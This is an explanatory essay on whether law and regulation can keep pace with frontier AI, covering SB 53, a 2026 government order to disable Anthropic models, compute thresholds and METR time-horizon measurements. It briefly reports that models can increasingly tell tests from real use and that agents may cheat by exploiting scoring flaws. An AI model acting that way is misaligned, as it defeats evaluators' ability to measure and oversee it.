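# Can AI governance keep pace with AI companies, and will companies or governments steer AI?

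## What it means to keep pace with AI and to steer it

AI governance consists of the arrangements that shape how people build and use AI, including statutes, agency rules, court rulings, technical standards, international agreements and AI companies' own policies. US state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the 2024 number, and enacted almost 150 of them (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). AI companies release stronger models every few months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, found that over roughly the same year, the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour.

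Whether public rules can keep pace with AI is a separate question from whether companies or governments will steer it. A government can make rules slowly and still steer AI, or make them quickly and fail to steer it. People often treat the two questions as one because they assume that whoever makes rules slowly must lose control.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for everybody. The government was slow by the usual measure, since Congress had passed no statute on when officials may stop a model's release and hundreds of millions of people already had access to Fable.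 The Commerce Department relied on export controls, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. These controls are a much older power over goods and technology that leave the country. But the order worked at once, and Anthropic switched the models off that same night even though it called the evidence behind the order weak.

California is the opposite case. Its legislature took up and passed SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, within 2025, which is quick for a legislature. The law makes large developers publish their safety policies, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that these requirements would formalize what it and many other leading developers already did. To address opposition, legislators also dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for a "large"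 developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to committee staff in the California Assembly. Much of the law required what leading firms had already chosen to do, but companies did not dictate it. The United States Studies Centre described them as divided over the law, with industry lobby groups opposed.

### Terms

Hard law means binding rules that courts or agencies can enforce. Soft law covers standards, codes, guidelines and pledges, which create expectations that courts cannot directly enforce. Soft law has the advantage of being relatively easy to update, as the think tank Chatham House pointed out in *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021).

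A rule can begin as soft law and become hard law. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and most such efforts were voluntary. SB 53 made the framework a legal duty for large developers, with penalties, turning what Brookings calls a patchwork of self-regulation into a statutory system. The text of a company's policy may hardly change, but the company can no longer drop it at will.

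Regulatory lag is the time between a technical change that calls for a rule and the day officials enforce a suitable one. The lag can continue after a legislature passes a law, because the law may not take effect for a long time or no agency may have the staff to apply it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a 2026 paper about robots that run on general-purpose AI, distinguishes delays in observing a change, in institutions' response to it, and in adjusting who gains and who loses. The broader claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it is called the pacing problem. It is closely related to the Collingridge dilemma. As *The Moral Check* (2026) summarizes it, a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, and hard to change later, when its effects are easier to foresee.

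A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. That definition shifts as models improve, which makes it less suitable for a statute, so SB 53 uses a numerical threshold. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that under SB 53, a frontier developer is one that has trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. These operations measure compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models.

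### The main actors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead among US developers, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, releases its models with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training and run the model without asking the company.

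Legislatures write statutes and executives carry them out, acting alone only within powers that the law already gives them. In the United States, the extent of those powers is disputed. When President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2, 2026, Just Security argued that he could not have imposed mandatory licensing without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues that the White House went on to build such a system anyway, through pressure and the threat of export controls. The Chinese government has fewer such limits. The James Madison Institute, a US think tank that opposes government vetting of models, says it holds a veto over which AI products its citizens can use.

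Agencies apply the rules from day to day. For example, the Commerce Department runs export controls, and under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their hacking abilities. Courts settle disputes and can block statutes. Federal judges have halted election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California over free speech. Standards bodies write technical specifications that companies may follow voluntarily and legislators sometimes make compulsory.

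Public testing institutes are the newest of these bodies. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and its US counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the US institute's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating national security risks and helping with voluntary standards. CAISSI has also tested Chinese models, including one from Z.ai. It has no power to grant or refuse licenses. Its independence from politics is uncertain. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

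### From training to release

Bengio and colleagues divide general-purpose AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. The right-hand column below gives examples of what a government could do at each stage. Some are laws today, and others are only proposals.

| Stage | What happens | Where a government could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Developers gather, clean and filter text, images and other material | Privacy and copyright rules |
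| Pre-training | Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process the data for weeks or months and produce a base model | Chip export controls, reporting of large computing clusters, licenses for large training runs |
| Post-training | Developers refine the base model with selected examples, rewards and penalties, and test it between rounds | Required safety tests and safety frameworks |
| System integration | Developers add filters, web access, tools and an interface | Required safeguards, such as watermarks on generated images |
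| Deployment and release | Staff, chosen customers or the public gain access | Review before release, limits on who may use the model |
| Monitoring and updates | Developers track problems and adjust the system | Incident reports, withdrawal orders, lawsuits |

A company can use an AI system internally well before releasing it to customers, and a rule that applies only at release does not cover that period. A developer that keeps the model's weights and sells access over the internet can later restrict or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. Once a developer has published the weights, it no longer controls the copies, so a withdrawal order would achieve little.

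Governments can also regulate actors other than the developer. Curl and Rozenshtein identify seven kinds of actor in the chain from chip production to harm: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, businesses that build applications, platforms that support or distribute them, and end users. The companies at the start of the chain are few and easy to find. Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, TSMC manufactures about 90% of advanced chips, and ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that leading factories need. But restricting chips hinders medical research as much as weapons development. Rules for applications and users can target a harmful use, but they require monitoring far more people. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers as companies, rather than regulating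 particular models or uses.

### Three tests of keeping pace

A government fully keeps pace with AI if its rules are in place before serious harm occurs, the rules still fit the technology when they take effect, and officials can check compliance. It may well meet only some of these conditions.

Judging whether rules exist before serious harm requires deciding which harm is serious and which rule would have helped. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The June order is hard to judge by this test. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak, or way around Fable's safeguards, that had led to a harmful result, so officials acted ahead of known harm, but they had no rule made for the purpose. Anthropic itself said that governments should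 be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

A rule fits if it still covers what it was meant to cover. SB 53's threshold counts the compute used in training. Developers have since found more ways to improve a model outside the main training run, for example by letting it work longer on each answer. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one and gives it much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. A model below the threshold may therefore have abilities that legislators associated with models above it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. Legislators replaced that power with an annual report advising them on changes, so updating the definition now takes another vote.

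Officials can find out fairly easily whether a chip shipment crossed a border or a company submitted a model for review. They have a much harder time learning whether a company's internal safety practices match its public promises, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that enforcement then rests on whistleblowers, audits and investigations. The two also ask whether any agency has the authority, expertise and budget to enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are enough to deter violations. Research on deterrence suggests that the certainty of getting caught matters far more than the size of the penalty, which is a reason to spend on inspection before raising fines. AI is also hard to inspect because outsiders know little about the systems that companies use internally. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a test run in good faith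 may miss a dangerous capability.

### Four decisions that make up steering

Steering AI means having the larger say in how fast capabilities grow, what companies build, who gets access and who bears the burdens. Agenda-setting power, the ability to shape which problems and options lawmakers consider, can influence these decisions long before any vote.

Companies set the day-to-day pace of AI development by deciding how much to spend on chips and research. Governments can slow it by restricting chips or, as some researchers propose, by licensing large training runs. They can also speed it up, for example by lifting such restrictions.

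Developers choose the training data, the abilities they aim for and the requests a model refuses. Governments have influence over these choices as large customers, and they sometimes press hard. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Defense Department designated the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

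Control over access to advanced AI models shifted within a few months of 2026. In the spring, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public over safety concerns. By May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order ruled out using the section on this framework to create mandatory licensing. The order against Anthropic followed ten days later. Officials then let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and lifted the remaining controls at the end of the month. At the government's request, OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 release on June 26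 with a small group of partners. The administration finalized the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October the public still did not know which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

The last decision is who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives false medical advice and a user acts on it. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the business that deployed it could have added a warning, a platform could have labeled the answer, and the user could have checked it. Tort law, the law of compensation for harm, tends to hold liable whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and Curl and Rozenshtein observe that reasonable people will disagree about who that is. Legislators can settle this by statute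 or leave it to courts, though some harms, such as lost jobs, may never come before a court.

### Five positions

Some people think law will keep falling behind AI, because models improve within months while most laws take years, and officials know less than the companies they oversee. Others think the lag is overstated, since existing laws, agencies and courts already cover much of what people do with AI. A third group thinks governments can keep up through adaptive governance, which means writing rules to be revised on a schedule or when the evidence changes.

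Some people expect companies to steer AI more than governments do, because companies have the models, the expertise and the money, and choose what to build before any official sees it. Others expect governments to keep more control, because companies depend on their laws, courts, contracts and borders, and because a government can order a model off the market.

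## The argument that law falls behind AI

Those who expect law to keep falling behind AI reason roughly like this:

1. AI capability grows exponentially, doubling again and again within months.
2. Laws change in small steps, and most of those steps take years.
3. A rule suits the technology that its drafters had in view.
4. Therefore a rule no longer suits the technology by the time officials enforce it, and serious harm can arrive first.

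The first two premises are older than today's AI. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, writing in The Bridge (2018), quotes a 2009 book by Larry Downes: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." The conclusion also depends on the third premise, which people rarely state.

### From cultural lag to the AI exponential

The American sociologist William Ogburn called this pattern cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that machines and other material things change first, and the laws and customs that depend on them adjust later, with a bad period in between. One of his cases was industrial accidents. Machine industry injured large numbers of American workers from about 1870, but an injured worker still had to sue and prove the employer at fault. Most US states replaced that system with workers' compensation only in the 1910s, a lag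 of about 40 years.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave another reason that has little to do with slow legislatures. It is known as the Collingridge dilemma and comes from his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, few people use it and few firms have built on it, so a government could change its design cheaply. But its harms depend on how millions of people will eventually use it, so lawmakers cannot yet tell which change to require. They wait for evidence, which comes in as use spreads. By the time the evidence justifies a rule, businesses have reorganized around the technology, suppliers have invested in it and customers rely on it, so changing it is expensive.

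Collingridge used the car as his example. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Dust was a real nuisance, and engineers could do something about it. Nobody then could have predicted the larger effects of cars confidently enough to restrict them, and by the time people understood those effects, they had built cities around cars.

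Even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would still lack knowledge of the technology's effects. Faster procedure shortens only the delay after the evidence is in. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, that is a reason to prefer models that a developer runs on its own servers, and can withdraw, over models whose weights anyone can copy.

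*The Moral Check* credits the idea of the pacing problem to Collingridge and to a 2011 book by Gary Marchant, an American law professor, and his co-editors. Marchant blamed the problem on laws that assume technology won't change, and he also thought legislatures, agencies and courts were getting slower.

Thierer agreed about the institutions. He borrowed the word "demosclerosis" from the journalist Jonathan Rauch, who used it for a government's gradual loss of the ability to adapt as new programs pile up on old ones. But Thierer thought the root cause was technology. Chips, sensors, software and data storage become cheaper and better, and inventors combine them, so progress in one field speeds up others. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in the two decades before he wrote. Consumers also get used to new products quickly and expect better ones,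 which makes it hard for a government to take anything away.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the argument to frontier models in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the treelike creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In four years, he wrote, models had gone from hardly being able to program to producing most of the software at the leading AI developers. He thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. He judged the first government actions of 2026 to be at least a year behind.

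Amodei's account of the years before that describes a Collingridge dilemma from a developer's point of view. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected AI to eventually bring risks such as help with biological weapons, but it did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. Most policymakers saw AI as something closer to a new consumer app. He concedes that even willing lawmakers would have struggled to design the right rules.

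### One premise, opposite policies

Thierer and Amodei agree that technology changes faster than law, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Thierer wants governments to replace what he calls inflexible, top-down regulation with soft law. He expects crackdowns to backfire because entrepreneurs will move to countries that treat them better. He thinks it is generally sound to see law's lag, known as the pacing problem, as a "pacing benefit," because old rules then hold back fewer useful inventions. But he accepts that some technologies could do enough harm to need oversight.

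Amodei wants binding law for frontier models, including a government power to block releases. He once held a position closer to Thierer's. Anthropic spent 2025 supporting laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, because it thought disclosure would provide the evidence for more precise rules later. Amodei says he changed his mind because the risks became concrete, above all when Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed what frontier models could do to computer security.

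Thierer and Amodei differ in what they expect to happen before a rule exists. If that period brings mostly better products, a late rule does little harm and a bad rule does a lot, but if it might bring an attack that kills many people, waiting is the more dangerous choice. Knowing how fast technology moves is not enough to tell which of them is right. Amodei reasons more like Thierer about medicine. Drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to pass through US or European regulation, and he worries that many good AI-designed drugs will overwhelm a system that assumes most candidates fail. He wants regulators to prepare faster approvals for them.

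### Where the time goes

Before a rule can work, somebody has to notice that AI has changed, enough people have to agree that the change calls for a rule, and drafters have to write one. Then companies and agencies have to apply it, and officials have to enforce it. Different things slow each stage, so a reform that speeds up only one may barely shorten the total lag.

A legislative committee will have trouble knowing how far AI has come if even a specialist can change her mind substantially within two months. The nonprofit METR tests AI models and publishes their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the group does not have the staff to test every notable model.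 Interpreting the results is harder still. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), her guess felt much too conservative, because an Anthropic model had reached about 12 hours, up from a record of about five a few weeks earlier. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Results from the two sets are hard to compare, but her first guess may have been about right.

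Regulators also know less about AI models than developers do. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) points out that many agencies lack the expertise to audit a model whose workings are opaque.

Lawmakers may not agree to act even when everybody has noticed a change. Currie and colleagues observe that rules often follow only after significant harm. To act before then, lawmakers have to restrict a product that voters like in order to prevent harm that has not happened. Amodei describes years when it was hard to convince most policymakers or companies that anything beyond a hands-off approach made sense.

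A statute has to define what it covers, which is hard for general-purpose AI because the danger depends on the use. A chatbot that answers customers' questions poses little risk, but the same chatbot may pose a high risk when people use it for mental health advice, so Currie and colleagues doubt that fixed categories work well. Drafters can also choose the wrong requirements. Amodei reports that when Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, items that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of its compliance work, while the list left out some of the largest risks. Such a mistake is harder to fix in a statute than in a company's own policy because the legislature has to vote again.

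Applying a new law takes time because companies have to prepare to comply and agencies have to hire staff and write guidance. Legislators often build this delay into the law. Parts of the European Union's AI Act, for example, apply only from August 2028.

An agency with a clear rule may still lack the staff to enforce it. Thierer quotes a US Food and Drug Administration official who, faced with hundreds of clinics selling unapproved stem cell treatments, said the agency lacked "the bandwidth to go after all of them at once." Passing laws faster would not remove this kind of lag.

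Thierer's other enforcement case is weaker. The US Justice Department tried to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s, but the slow case ended in a much milder settlement. Thierer says this happened because the market had moved on, with Firefox and Chrome competing against Microsoft's browser. Those rivals cannot explain the settlement, because the department agreed to it in November 2001, three years before the first full version of Firefox and almost seven before Chrome. An appeals court had thrown out the breakup order earlier that year.

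In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu considers the lag over once a government changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, or delivers money or other support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. He adds that a government can react quickly to everything it sees and still lag badly if companies report only a small share of what they deploy.

### How much AI changes while a rule is in the making

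Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every D months and a rule takes L months to put in place. In that time the measure doubles L/D times, growing by a factor of 2^(L/D).

Estimates of D usually come from METR's time horizons, and they have fallen. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) found that frontier models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole period and about 131 days since 2023. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

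| Doubling time | Growth during a 4-month rule | Growth during a 12-month rule | Growth during a 24-month law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 196 days | 1.5 times | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| 131 days | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 times | 10 times | 102 times |

Because L is in the exponent, halving the time a rule takes does much more than halve the change. At the fastest rate, the change is a hundredfold for a law that takes two years and tenfold for one that takes a year. If lawmakers think a rule can withstand a fourfold change, they have the time of two doublings, which is 14 months at the 2025 rate and a little over seven months at the newest one.

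Small errors in D matter for the same reason. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under every variation tried. But even an error of up to 10% in the 3.6-month estimate would put the figure for a two-year law anywhere from 67 to 170, so "roughly a hundredfold" is a loose estimate.

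Under the formula, the gap widens only if AI progress speeds up or lawmaking slows down, although people who make the pacing argument often say that it keeps widening. If D and L both stay fixed, AI advances by the same multiple during every two-year lawmaking process, however advanced it already is. METR's figures suggest that AI progress is speeding up, since the two-year multiple calculated from them rises from about 11 to about 100. Marchant also claims that legal institutions are getting slower, which would widen the gap further.

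L can also be measured in two ways. One is how long people go without protection, which runs from the change in AI to the first day of enforcement. The other is how out of date a rule is, which runs from the day its wording became final, because legislators can keep amending a bill to fit new models until they vote. A law that took three years to negotiate may be only months out of date when it takes effect, while one that passed in a month but starts to apply two years later will be more out of date.

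### What a time horizon measures

METR starts with people. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent try each task six times. Reviewers check whether the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls, the chance of completing a task that takes people t hours is

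1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

which is exactly one half when t equals h.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also may not have even odds on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

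The level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth rate, partly because long tasks are expensive to time. METR's January 2026 task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The model that surprised Cotra had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. Errors like these matter less to the 2^(L/D) calculation, which uses only the growth rate, unless they affect newer models more than older ones.

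A hundredfold longer time horizon still does not mean a hundredfold greater risk, partly because equal multiples are not equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of about 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks of about two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth looks more impressive than it was, but models have since passed that range, so this does not account for the recent growth.

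The tasks are also unusual in having clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate, which are the conditions where developers find it easiest to train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speedup concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's November update also covered work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful.

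The writer Ramez Naam (2026) pushes this objection furthest in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in an extrapolation of METR's chart with the length in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use of AI. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because the 26.7-hour figure is reconstructed from another index of AI ability rather than measured by METR, and staff may give models tasks that nobody could complete. Those problems could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it. Most real work is messier than a benchmark, so governments may have more time to make rules about AI in hospitals or schools than the table suggests.

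Rules about hacking may have less time to catch up. Cybersecurity is among the fields METR tests, and success there is often easy to check because the intruder either got in or didn't. A small improvement in a model can also raise the risk sharply, since a model that completes nine of the ten steps in an attack does little damage by itself, while one that completes all ten may do a great deal. The harm also depends on who can use the model and how well the targets have prepared, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

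### How a compute threshold goes stale

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations appeared in federal policy almost two years before California's legislature passed the law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used the same number when it told developers to report very large training runs.

Training methods had improved in the meantime. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, or three times in 24 months. At that rate, a model as good as one that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would need about an eighth as many by late 2025, or 1.25 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so the exact factor may not hold for a skill such as finding security flaws. But the compute needed is clearly falling,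 and shortcuts outside the main training run, such as distillation, reduce it further.

A fixed threshold will also, in time, cover models that have become ordinary, because developers keep buying more chips and more of them train models above it every year. Legislators cannot fix both problems by moving the threshold. If they raise it to exempt ordinary models, they also exempt more small models with dangerous abilities, and if they lower it, they cover more ordinary ones.

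Lawmakers use compute anyway because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. Even Amodei, whose essay is about how fast AI changes, would use a compute threshold to decide which models need outside testing. An outdated threshold does less damage when it only triggers testing, because an ordinary model above it just undergoes a test that it will pass. However, a dangerous model below the threshold would still go untested.

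### Whether slow rules must fail

The 2^(L/D) calculation measures how much AI changes while governments make a rule. Concluding that law cannot keep up also requires assuming that the rule becomes outdated at the same rate. People rarely state this assumption, and it holds much better for some rules than for others.

A rule meant to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons by making developers remove certain scientific papers from their training data loses its point once models can look the papers up on the internet or work out the missing steps. A ban on releasing any model that gives an amateur substantial help in making such a weapon would still apply after a hundredfold change in capability, because it names an outcome and doesn't mention how models work. Disclosure rules also age slowly, because a law that makes a company publish its safety procedures covers whatever procedures the company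 has that year. Amodei gives much the same reason for having started with transparency, which did not require lawmakers to know in advance where the danger would come from.

Outcome rules are harder to enforce, however. An official can check a list of removed papers directly, but checking for "substantial help to an amateur" requires a test, and tests also go out of date. By May 2026, METR's tasks could not reliably measure the best models. Writing a statute about outcomes therefore moves most of the aging from the statute to the tests. This helps because testers can work much faster than legislators. METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026 and added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, all without the vote that changing the definition in SB 53 would require.

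For some harms, an outcome rule also comes too late unless testing happens before release. Punishing a developer after an epidemic would do little for the people who caught the disease.

Lawmakers still have to know which outcomes to name. Amodei would let the government block a model only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. This limit protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it also means officials could not block a model over a fifth kind of risk until legislators had recognized it and amended the law. Faster drafting would shorten only the time it takes to amend the law.

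## The argument that the lag is overstated

The pacing argument is based on how long a government takes to adopt a new rule. That delay matters much less if an existing rule covers the harm, or if AI changes daily life more slowly than it improves in the laboratory. Waiting may also produce a better rule.

### Laws that already apply

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that the general law of injuries, contracts, property and crime is as ready for AI as it was for earlier inventions. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes. Cloning a voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings is fraud whether or not any statute mentions voice cloning. Dickinson expects laws written for one technology to cause harm themselves, because they can lock in early designs and large technology companies will help write them.

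US discrimination law already applies to decisions made by software. In 2022 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, whose hiring software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, under a 1967 age discrimination law. The company settled for $365,000 a year later. An applicant had exposed the practice by applying again with a later birth date and getting an interview. A model that learned the same bias from graduation years would break the same law, but applicants would find it harder to detect.

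The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a much broader power since 1938, to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its probe of AI companies began in the summer of 2026, and in October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each company received 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It needed no AI statute for any of this. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

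A demand for documents only starts a case, though, and the FTC's power is limited. A practice is legally unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, and deception requires a misleading claim or omission. A developer that is honest with its customers but sells a model that helps a stranger build a weapon is not clearly doing either. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. Its broad power also lets officials choose their targets. The focus on Anthropic appeared to Curi to confirm the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. Dickinson counts biased enforcement among the dangers of new technology laws, but existing laws can be enforced with bias too.

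Courts can also take years to work out what an old statute means for AI. The publisher Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in May 2020, the month OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Ross had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to build an AI search tool. A federal appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' victory on September 29, 2026, more than five years after Ross had closed. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, it was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, the exception that lets people use copyrighted work without permission.

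Even this ruling left open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. The judges stressed that Ross was not a generative AI case (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks their reasoning should worry chatbot developers anyway (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). But two federal judges in California had sided with Anthropic and Meta on training in 2025, for different reasons. In the consolidated copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, the parties were still arguing in October over whether the judge could decide without a trial. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported that US courts had not settled the matter by November 5.

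Liability law is also limited because somebody usually has to get hurt before anyone can sue. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California after her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If they win, the judgment may make every developer more careful about medical advice. However, lawsuits deter a company only up to the amount it can lose, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any developer owns.

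The attorneys general of eight US states also sued OpenAI on October 14. Many of their claims resembled those that Meta had settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The Meta settlement is good evidence that general law can reach a new industry, but it came more than 20 years after Facebook's launch.

### Which changes create a legal problem

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) thinks it is misleading to picture law and technology as runners in a race, because most inventions need no response from law. An electric can opener, for example, saves time and raises no legal question. She also retells the story of a Vermont justice of the peace who said he could not decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of him, since the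 ordinary law of property or contract would have been enough.

An invention does cause legal problems when it lets people do something new that existing rules handle badly. Bennett Moses distinguishes four kinds of problems, and AI has produced examples of all four.

| Problem | Earlier example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| New conduct needs its own rule | Traffic rules for cars | Reports of critical safety incidents at AI developers |
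| Nobody knows how an old rule applies | Whether frozen embryos are children or property in a divorce | Whether training on copyrighted books is fair use |
| A rule covers too much or too little | A disability law that seemed not to protect people whose genes only predicted a disease | A compute threshold that misses small models with dangerous abilities |
| A rule rests on a fact that is no longer true | Landowners' rights to all the air above their land, before aircraft | Public comment procedures that assume each letter cost somebody some effort |

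The pacing argument is weaker because a measure of AI capability can double several times without creating new legal problems. A model that translates ten times as well creates few of them, while a much smaller improvement in designing viruses may create a serious one.

But Bennett Moses does not dismiss the worry. Lawmakers who ban vehicles from a park can decide in advance whether the ban covers bicycles, but however carefully they draft, they cannot decide whether it covers a machine that nobody has imagined. The result can be unpredictable. In the embryo dispute, which arose from a Tennessee divorce, the trial judge treated the embryos as children, an appeals court gave the couple joint control, and the state's supreme court held that they were neither persons nor property. Bennett Moses concludes that wording a statute to be neutral between technologies is not enough, and that courts,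 agencies and law reform bodies must also be able to correct it.

### Law's part in making technology

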